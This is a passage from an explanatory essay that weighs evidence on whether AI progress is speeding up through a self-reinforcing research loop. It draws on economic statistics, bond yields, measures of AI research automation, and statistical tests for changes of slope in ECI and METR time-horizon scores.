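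The loop could also sustain itself for only a limited time. If a training run has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half, and further improvements to that part save little more. Some methods also have natural limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's potential speed can become at most twice as fast.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar pattern when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain, and the returns on that spending fell much more slowly. Doubling the number of AI agents therefore does not yet have the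 same effect as doubling the number of researchers, which weakens the assumption that research input rises in proportion to A.

### Five signatures

A signature is an observable pattern that a self-reinforcing speed-up should produce and that a rival explanation should not. Each of the following patterns counts against a different rival:

| Signature | Rival explanation it counts against |
|---|---|
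| Growth stays faster after the first surprise | A one-time invention |
| Several independent measures speed up | A flawed or leaked test |
| Outside inputs don't account for the extra growth | More money, chips or staff |
| Doubling times go on shrinking | A new steady rate, or a burst that fades |
| Progress speeds up most where AI does more of the research | A cause that affects the whole field |

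The first sign takes several measurements to confirm, and a self-reinforcing loop is harder to recognise early than a sudden change to a faster rate. In the earlier example with β at 0.7, the second doubling comes only about two months early, a gap that ordinary variation could easily produce.

Measures are independent only if they can't share the same error, so a score that combines many tests isn't independent of those tests. The computation needed to reach a fixed score and the time people take to finish a research project are better checks on each other. But a self-reinforcing loop wouldn't have to raise every measure, because it depends only on the abilities that help improve algorithms. AI could advance faster and faster at programming and mathematics while its effect on the wider economy hardly changed. Flat economic statistics would therefore be strong evidence against a broad acceleration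 but only weak evidence against a narrow one.

To test whether research inputs explain faster progress, Cunningham and colleagues combine them, weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. For example, if staff account for a third of spending and double every year, while computing accounts for two thirds and triples, total research input grows about 2.6-fold a year. If the return to research is 1, algorithms should also become 2.6 times as efficient each year. If they instead became five times as efficient each year while staff and computing grew as before, something else would have to explain the difference.

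Some inputs can be part of the loop. Better AI brings in revenue, which a developer can spend on more chips to make the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could sustain an acceleration even without better algorithms. A larger budget from investors would have the same effect on training compute, so distinguishing the two requires knowing where the money came from. So far, outside investment has paid for most of the leading companies' spending. That money is an outside input, even if good AI results encouraged investors to provide it.

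Shrinking doubling times are the most demanding sign, and even the chip industry's speed-up in the mid-1990s lacked them. In the earlier example, the doubling time takes five doublings to fall by more than half. A quantity that initially doubles every four months can do that in less than two years, while one that initially doubles every two years needs most of a decade. Fast-moving measures can therefore reveal a loop much sooner than economic data.

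Comparing fields where AI contributes different amounts to research can help identify the cause of a speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when researchers try to make a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take expensive training runs to test. If cheaper chips or higher spending were the cause, both kinds of work might speed up together. The comparison should use the change in each field's pace since AI began to help, because researchers may have used AI first in fields that were already moving quickly. Comparing companies is less reliable, since those with the best AI usually have the most money too.

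### Measuring how much of the research AI does

This last test requires data on how much of the research AI actually does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of such automation and its effects. Several of them concern whether people can still supervise the work, but these bear most directly on a speed-up:

| Measure | Sign of more automation | Other possible causes |
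|---|---|---|
| Computation needed for a fixed test score | It falls faster | Better data, or methods that benefit from larger training runs |
| Researchers' time | More goes to directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Number of researchers | It falls | Less funding or a change of strategy |
| Use of computing power | More goes to AI working inside the company than to serving customers | Market conditions or more efficient models |
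| Computing's share of research spending | It rises | Larger training runs or dearer chips |
| Staff reports of time saved | They rise | The novelty of the tools |
| Actions AI may take without approval | The list grows | Written rules that differ from practice |

They also recommend experiments that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If AI systems alone did better than the mixed teams, people would no longer be adding much to those tasks. These experiments are expensive, though, and short, well-defined tasks leave out much of what makes research difficult.

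Research headcount is particularly hard to interpret. AI can make the work that humans still do more valuable, so companies might hire more researchers until automation is nearly complete. A rise in headcount would then be consistent with either little automation or a great deal.

Chan and colleagues also warn that most of these measures record automation only after it has happened, and may be far from proportional to progress. If AI did almost all the work but people still set the direction of research, the measures could show very high automation with little acceleration. If AI then set the direction too, progress might speed up dramatically while the measures barely changed, as Amdahl's law would suggest. Automation figures are useful only alongside direct measurements of progress. The companies would collect most of the data, and might understate automation if they feared government intervention.

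Some of the missing information would be cheap to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers alone would hardly help but doubling both would, computing power is the bottleneck. A more reliable but more expensive method, which Ho and Whitfill also propose, is to randomly assign computing budgets to research teams and compare their results. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems as researchers, although their second estimate of the loop's strength depends directly on that spending.

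## Tests in economic statistics

If computers were about to speed up growth in the whole economy, official statistics might already show some signs of it. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for such signs in American data. He defines an economic singularity as growth of more than 20 percent a year. He doubted that cheap computation alone would transform the economy, because people can't eat electronic output, and making things also takes labour, energy and materials. He first circulated the paper in 2015, and an economics journal published the final version, Nordhaus (2021).

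### How easily information replaces other inputs

In the model, an economy produces its output Y from two inputs. One is information capital, such as computers and software. K is the amount of it and A is how much each unit can do. The other input, L, is labour, which also stands in for everything else. Then

growth of Y = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

In a competitive economy, α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. As computers improve, AK grows much faster than L, and everything depends on what then happens to α. That is decided by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily information can replace labour:

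α/(1 − α) = constant × (AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If σ is below 1, capital's share shrinks towards zero, and output per person eventually stops growing, however good the computers become. If σ is exactly 1, the share stays the same and growth is steady. If σ is above 1, the share rises towards 100 percent. The economy then consists almost entirely of information capital producing more information capital, and its growth rate rises without limit.

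How soon this happens depends heavily on how far σ is above 1. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share passes 80 percent. It was roughly 40 percent around 2015. The formula gives the increase in effective capital per worker that would take it from 40 to 80 percent:

| σ | Increase needed in AK/L | Years needed at 13 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 times | 29 |
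| 1.5 | 216 times | 44 |
| 1.25 | 7,776 times | 73 |
| 1.1 | 360 million times | 161 |

In his own example, σ is 1.25 and computers improve by 10 percent a year. The growth rate exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. In year 80, wages rise by 200 percent a year, even though workers' share of income is falling toward zero.

In this example, computers improve at a steady 10 percent a year. Robin Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant. In Good's mechanism, by contrast, better machines speed up innovation itself. The model can therefore show whether the economy is shifting towards information, but not whether AI research will become self-reinforcing.

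### Six tests on data to about 2015

The model implies several patterns that should appear as a singularity approaches. Nordhaus checked six of them:

| Predicted pattern | American data | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Estimates of 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948–2014 | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | None |
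| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell by 0.2 percent a year in 2000–2012 | Negative | None |
| Information's share of all capital rises | 4.6 percent in 1960, 9.1 percent in 1990 and 10.1 percent in 2012 | Positive | Over a century away |
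| Productivity speeds up in industries that use computers | No general speed-up between 1987 and 2014 | Negative | None |

The first test matters most and is the least conclusive. The estimate of σ is below 1 if the statistics allow for technology that steadily favours capital or labour, and slightly above 1 if they don't. Even the simplest favourable estimate, 1.08, would put 80 percent about two centuries away at the growth rate used above. But σ need not stay constant. An AI system that could do everything a worker does would replace labour far more easily than a spreadsheet can, so estimates based on older machines are of little use for predicting its effect.

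Productivity here means total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. There was no rise, and one would not have proved much anyway, because many things other than computers can cause it. Real wages should also have grown faster and faster, but their growth fell from 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 percent between 2000 and 2013.

Both positive results are weak. Some of the increase in capital's share may come from housing or measurement problems. Information's share of the capital stock, which includes information-processing equipment and intellectual property, rose by only one percentage point between 1990 and 2012, even as the internet spread. Companies bought far more computing power, but its price fell so quickly that computers' share fell from 0.7 to 0.5 percent.

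The sixth test addresses a common objection from Silicon Valley that official figures miss much of the benefit of digital products. If statisticians underestimate improvements in the computers that airlines buy, those improvements should show up as unexplained productivity growth in airlines. Productivity in air transport grew by 2.7 percent a year, the second-highest rate of any industry but far below the 7.6 percent in computers and electronics.

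This check doesn't cover products that households buy directly. Nordhaus puts household purchases of information technology at about 2.5 percent of the economy. He supposes that the figures understate productivity growth in that technology by 10 percentage points a year, which he considers an upper bound. He gives the resulting error for the whole economy as 0.025 points a year, but 2.5 percent of 10 points is 0.25 points, a quarter of measured productivity growth in 2000–2014. Mismeasurement could therefore matter more than he allowed, though an error of constant size would not hide an acceleration.

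He also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were getting cheaper quickly. Such a shift could raise growth at most to the rate of the fastest-improving sector, so it could not produce a singularity. Across as many as 90 categories of spending since 1929, a shift away from such goods was slightly more common. People bought more of them but spent a smaller share of their money on them, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

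Nordhaus intended the tests to be updated over time, but his data end between 2012 and 2015, so his verdicts apply to the economy before large language models. Newer figures can still be compared with his projections. At the pace he measured, capital's share should be about five points higher in 2026 than in 2015. If it had instead risen by ten points over that period and kept rising at that rate, it would reach 80 percent shortly before 2060. A single unusual decade can move the implied date by forty years. The dates are also straight-line extrapolations, so they assume that the trend will not break, which is the question in dispute.

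### Whether the kind of automation changed

A new kind of automation might change which jobs are affected before it affects many jobs. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, looked for such a change in 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. Hanson reasoned in *Automation*, on Overcoming Bias, that most revolutions grow out of earlier trends. He was responding partly to a claim at an October 2019 presidential debate that automation could eliminate about a quarter of American jobs within ten years.

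The study compared several ways of predicting which jobs were automated. Pay, employment and two expert measures of a job's vulnerability to automation together explained about 15 percent of the variation. Twenty-five ordinary features of the jobs, chosen from 251 in a government database, explained about 55 percent. Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* gives as examples whether equipment sets the pace of the work and how important it is to repeat the same tasks. Picking the best 25 of 251 features would improve the fit somewhat by chance, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap.

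The job features that predicted automation did not change over the twenty years. If machine learning had begun to automate jobs that need judgement or conversation, repetitive work should have predicted automation less well than before. The jobs themselves gradually became more suitable for traditional automation, which Hanson suggests happened because machines had taken over neighbouring tasks.

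This is good evidence that no large change in the type of automation had happened by 2019, but the reports end before modern language models came into wide use. Scholl and Hanson also found that increases in automation predicted no change in pay or employment. Their conclusion that workers have little to fear even from a revolution doesn't follow, because a revolution in their sense would be a different kind of automation from the one they measured.

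### Would a breakout appear in such figures?

In a forum discussion of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a commenter objected that Nordhaus was looking at the wrong evidence. If AI begins to improve itself only after it crosses some threshold, the commenter argued, past economic data can't contain any sign of what follows. The breakout in research would happen before anything unusual appeared in the economy.

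Arithmetic supports part of this objection. A sector adds to the economy's productivity growth roughly in proportion to its share of spending. If AI accounted for 1 percent of spending and its productivity growth jumped from 10 to 40 percent a year, the whole economy's productivity growth would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, which would take years to distinguish from ordinary variation. Similarly, productivity in computer and electronics manufacturing grew by 11 percent a year between 1987 and 2000 without causing any comparable change elsewhere.

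Nordhaus gives another reason why warning might come late. Cutting an aeroplane's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none raises it without limit. Statistics from the two-pilot years would not show how close the last step was. He argues that people have so far kept finding new tasks as machines took over old ones, but accepts that sufficiently intelligent machines could automate tasks faster than new ones appear.

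The objection is weaker if the change is gradual. Developers would have to buy chips and build data centres before AI did much of the economy's work, so the share of information capital should rise before productivity does. Spending on AI is now large enough that the share could rise in this way. But a boom in outside investment would cause the same rise, so economists can't identify the cause from the figures that respond early.

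The tests rule out a breakout that had already spread through the American economy by 2014. This counts against the stronger claims of the 1990s and 2000s that faster computing was already producing faster progress everywhere. It also counts, more weakly, against expecting a breakout soon. In a discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter argued that periods of acceleration tend to cluster, so decades of relative stagnation might delay the next one by at least 20 to 40 years. The commenter still gave a meaningful probability to a singularity coming soon, and thought Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data.

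### Expectations in the bond market

Bond prices avoid the lag because investors can react to a change before it happens. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out in a 2023 essay that expectations of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them much richer in twenty years or to kill everyone, so lenders would demand more interest. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, so the three concluded that either such AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

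Their paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), bases this on a standard equation:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption, ρ measures impatience and the risk of dying, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent would give an unprecedented 31 percent.

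This makes interest rates look like a very sensitive test, but the equation assumes that investors are certain. Suppose instead that they see some chance of growth jumping from 1 to 30 percent in twenty years' time. The same assumptions then give these rates for a 30-year bond:

| Chance that growth jumps after 20 years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 2.3 percent |
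| 50 percent | 4.1 percent |
| 90 percent | 8.3 percent |
| 100 percent | 11.7 percent |

The rate responds weakly because a bond is worth most to its owner if nothing special happens, and that outcome largely determines the bond's price unless it is unlikely. A 50 percent chance of extinction within the 30 years would have almost the same effect, giving a rate of 4.3 percent. Low rates can therefore rule out that investors are nearly certain of explosive growth, but not that they give it a one in ten chance.

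Chow and colleagues also tested whether real interest rates rise with growth. Earlier research had often found little connection, or even a negative one. They thought this was partly because those studies had estimated expected inflation from past inflation. They instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields show the real rate directly, and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. Real rates were higher where expected growth was higher, and high rates also tended to precede fast growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But the American bond data began only in 1999, so most of the 10- to 20-year periods overlap and are not independent evidence. The data also come from ordinary economies, so applying the result to 30 percent growth is a long extrapolation.

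The economics blog Marginal Revolution objected in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth's effect on interest rates depends on what people gain. If AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar could remain valuable however rich they become, and they would still have a reason to save. The same is true if people mainly care about being richer than others. Chow and colleagues accept both exceptions, though fear of extinction would still raise rates. Greater uncertainty about future growth could lower them.

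Interest rates also depend on who gets the gains. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human labour and raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. This can happen if most of the gains go to shareholders, while buyers of safe bonds expect to have less to spend.

Recent yields have moved in the direction Maresca's model allows. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term American yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. The declines were larger than chance would readily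 explain and did not depend on any one, two or three releases.

They then used the forecasting site Metaculus to divide the releases into those after which forecasters expected general AI sooner and those after which they expected it later. Yields fell mainly around the first group, so good news about AI progress coincided with lower rates, whereas the simple theory predicts higher ones. In a standard model, the fall in yields around the average release would mean that investors had cut either their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Thirty such cuts to the growth forecast would add up to about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe.

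Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. The gains from AI may go to wealthy households that save much of their income, which would increase demand for safe bonds, or investors may expect AI to improve the government's finances. They can't tell from their data which is right. They also cite a study by Björkegren, which found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Downloadable models may spread the gains more widely, so this contrast is consistent with the first explanation but doesn't establish it. Until economists know why yields fall on good news about AI, low long-term rates are poor evidence that investors expect slow progress.

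## Tests for a change of slope in public AI capability scores

Test scores respond to better AI much sooner than economic statistics do. Public scores show one clear change of slope, in 2024, and no clear second one in 2026. Both findings depend on a statistical method that works poorly with few data points, and the available series cover only a few years.

### One line or two

An analyst who suspects a break first fits a single straight line to the scores:

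score = a + b × t

Here t is time and b is the number of points gained per year. The analyst then fits a line that can bend once, on a date T:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

The last term is zero before T, and c is the change in slope after T. The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because setting c to zero gives the straight line. A better fit is therefore evidence of a change in slope only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

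A common way to decide is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra quantity the analyst has to estimate:

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln(n)

S is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the line, n is the number of scores and k is the number of estimated quantities. The version with the lower BIC wins. The bent line has two extra quantities, c and T, so it has to reduce S by a minimum amount:

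| Number of scores | Reduction in squared error needed to prefer a break |
|---|---|
| 11 | 35 percent |
| 20 | 26 percent |
| 50 | 14 percent |
| 100 | 9 percent |

The penalty counts the break date as one extra parameter, which can be too lenient when the analyst has tried many dates and kept the best. If tests at ten dates were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40 percent. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5 percent. To correct for the search, the analyst can simulate thousands of series with no break and the same scatter as the real data, find the best break date in each, and count how often the fit improves at least as much as it did in the real data.

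The simulated scatter must also be realistic. If shocks accumulate, as Farmer and Lafond found for technology costs, the resulting drift easily produces false positives in a slope-change test that assumes independent errors.

### Lucky records and scales that stretch

Charts of AI progress usually include only the models that set a record when they came out. This keeps small, cheap models from hiding the trend, but it also favours lucky scores. Among three equally good models, the highest score will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above their true level, and among 30 it will be about two. If developers release more models each year, the record can therefore rise faster even if the models improve at the same pace.

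A chart with only a few records is also very sensitive to each of them. Epoch AI's published ECI scores for four of OpenAI's leading models seem to show progress getting faster and faster:

| Model | ECI | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

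If GPT-5 had scored two points higher, the last two rates would both be between 14 and 15, and the second speed-up would disappear.

Changing the tests causes a different problem. Models eventually answer nearly every question on a test, so researchers have to keep adding harder ones and connect them to the old ones. One way is to assume that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

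1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best match all the results. Models that took both old and new tests connect the two. If there are few of them, an error in the connection can bend the trend line around the time the new tests take over.

Even with a perfect fit, a point may not mean the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no measure comparable to the Celsius scale, on which one more degree is always the same increase in heat. If so, a bend in the scores could come from the scale, which is a good reason to distrust small changes in slope. The scale is a less convincing explanation for a large bend that appears at about the same time on differently built scales,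 unless those scales rely on similar tests.

### The ECI's bend in 2024

Epoch's first analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, used data up to December 2025. It found that the best ECI score had grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year, so the old one was about 8.

Between April 2024 and December 2025, the record would have risen by about 13 points at the old rate, but it rose by about 25 at the new rate. An error of two or three points in a single score could not produce that difference. The exact date of the change is much less certain, because a line that bends a few months earlier or later would fit nearly as well.

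### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time human experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. AI agents seemed to fail more because they could not string many steps together than because they lacked the skill for any single step.

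METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then try each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally METR fits a curve to each model's results, which has the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (L/H)^s)

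L is how long the task takes a person, and s determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time skilled people need for a task, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the model's chance on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of skilled newcomers to a project, and someone who already knew it would often be faster.

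METR's first estimate was that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and calculated the trend again:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

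The new series reuses the old estimates for the years before 2023. With either set of tasks, the doubling time is shorter for later starting dates, as expected if growth sped up. But METR gave no uncertainty range for the period since 2024. Its ranges also cover only the variation from drawing different tasks and repeating the runs, so they leave out the uncertainty from having few record-setting models, of which the new series included only 11.

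The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the starting date because progress was uneven. On the new tasks, the GPT-4 versions of March and November 2023 had almost the same horizon, 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. The horizon doubled every five months on average when measured from the March version, and every 3.8 months when measured from the November version.

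Changing the tasks also made progress since 2023 look about 20 percent faster, even though the models were the same. The estimates for the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put the effect at up to 20 percent for recent models, whose horizons had been too high. A 20 percent cut, about a third of a doubling, would lengthen the average doubling time between late 2023 and Opus 4.5 from 3.8 months to 4.0, so it hardly weakens the evidence for a break.

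The break was hard to see at the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He had been looking for a speed-up and had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025. More than a year after Epoch's break date, he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not much faster.

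### Four measures and eight curves

A stricter test is whether a curve with a break predicts later scores better than a straight line does. A break found by chance will usually fail this test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied the test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and a score based on WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

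Epoch tried eight curves, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date. For one of them, Epoch used the BIC to decide whether to include a break. It fitted each curve to the early data, compared the predictions with scores from the following months, then added one more data point and repeated. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the data used for each fit.

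Epoch prepared four versions of the data to check whether its choice of models mattered. One included only models that set a record, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day equal weight, so that a month with many releases would not count more than a month with few. Epoch also removed individual points or short stretches of data to see whether a different curve would fit best. The main conclusions held up in both sets of checks.

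On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with one straight line from 2023 onward. Overall, separate lines for reasoning models and all other models described the data best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several curves that keep accelerating also fit individual measures well, so the data are not enough to tell whether progress moved to a new steady rate or kept speeding up.

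On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change of slope. The result is a reason not to assume the acceleration was general, but it doesn't show that progress on WeirdML continued at its old pace.

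### A new way to train models

A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch notes that developers also began to use more computing power on each answer around then, and the effects of the two changes can't be separated using the scores.

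A jump in scores can shift the estimated date of a bend, so this explanation could still fit the ECI's estimated break in April 2024, five months before September. Suppose that scores rose by 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped by 3 points and then rose by 15 points a year. The later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one in April. A model that forces the two lines to join would therefore tend to put the bend months before the jump.

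AI systems were probably too weak in 2024 to have caused the speed-up by doing AI research. On METR's new tasks, GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of only five or six minutes. The clearest gains have been in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, as this kind of training requires. A one-off jump followed by a steeper line also looks more like the effect of a new method than of a feedback loop, which would start slowly and speed up.

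In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, which can look like self-improvement, but people devised the method, chose the problems and decided how to check the answers. In the loop that Good described, the better model itself would come up with the next improvement in how models are built.

The faster growth from a new method might still last only a few years. If developers raise reinforcement learning's share of their training compute from 1 to 50 percent, its compute grows 50-fold, before counting growth in the total. After that, its share can at most double, and further growth depends mainly on larger budgets. The slope might then become shallower, as the chip industry's did after its faster schedule of the 1990s. There was no clear sign of such a slowdown in public scores by the autumn of 2026.

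### Horizons longer than a working day

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the January 2026 tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the length of the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of them.

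METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the 95 percent range as 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that range is 2.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 11 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The range is too wide to show whether Mythos was ahead of the trend or behind it.

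The flatness of the success curve also makes the 50 percent horizon sensitive to small measurement errors. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14 hours at 50 percent success and one hour at 80 percent. To fit both figures, the type of curve METR uses must be very flat, with a 57 percent chance of success on an eight-hour task. If the measured success rate at that length were five percentage points higher and the curve equally flat, the 50 percent horizon would rise from 14 hours to about 21. One or two faulty tasks could have an effect of that size.

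In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks, including much longer ones and some that call for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks still doubles about every 3.6 months (about 110 days). This is close to the pace since 2024 and much faster than the original seven months. The results on longer tasks therefore support the 2024 break and show no sign of another.

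The models did worse on the judgement tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The models are improving. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two ratings a year apart are not enough to measure a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

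### Whether 2026 brought a second break

The case for a second break began with Claude Mythos Preview, which came out about two months after Opus 4.6. Todd found that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which the company calculates from its own selection of tests. On METR's tasks, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos a horizon of four hours at 80 percent success, four times Todd's figure for Opus 4.6. At one doubling every four months, a fourfold increase would take eight months.

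Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. A developer can't make its models five times larger every two months, so a gain from size would be a one-time jump in level. Before METR published its result, Todd had estimated an 80 percent horizon of about six hours and called this a key figure to watch. METR's result was four hours, clearly better than Opus 4.6 but below his estimate.

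He also considered whether growth in the time horizon will naturally speed up, because a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks may be able to do so over several months. A commenter objected that junior programmers who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't automatically run a project that lasts years. The longer task needs skills that the shorter one doesn't, so the argument for a speed-up is plausible but far from certain.

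Mythos looked less unusual on Epoch's index. Outsiders estimated its score at about 161. The best score had been 150 in August 2025, and at 15 points a year it would have reached about 160 by the following spring. But the estimates for Mythos were not independent measurements, because they were converted from Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale. Todd had also heard that the converted score was slightly too high, because Anthropic had set its scale using a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch had. This kind of error doesn't change the slope of Anthropic's own series, but it can create a false jump when someone combines the two series.

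Later public models are stronger evidence of a change of slope than Mythos alone, because they show whether faster growth continued after the first surprise. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best ECI score rose by 17 points in about 13 months, or 16 points a year. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports similar growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. It compares this with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

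The difference between 14 and 16 points a year is too small to establish a break. If six models set records at regular intervals over a year, and each score is typically off by two points, the slope is uncertain by about five points a year in either direction. A measured slope of 16 could then reflect a true slope anywhere from 11 to 21. If the errors are about that size, the public scores rule out another doubling of the growth rate but are consistent with a speed-up of a third.

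The ECI and METR's new results also agree fairly well. Naam notes that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At the ECI's rate of 16 points a year, the horizon should double every 3.8 months, close to the 3.6 months measured on METR's newer tasks. This agreement makes a large hidden break in either measure less likely, though the check isn't fully independent because both depend heavily on programming.

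The record can also steepen when one developer overtakes another, even if neither has sped up. If a developer starts behind but improves faster, the record follows the leader's line until the newcomer overtakes it, then follows the newcomer's steeper line. Todd sees a similar effect in revenue. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which was growing faster, had become a larger share of the total. Anthropic's own growth also rose sharply in early 2026, so its larger share doesn't explain all of the acceleration. If the overtaking developer keeps up its faster pace, the change in the record's slope lasts, but it comes from a change of leader rather than a new feedback loop.

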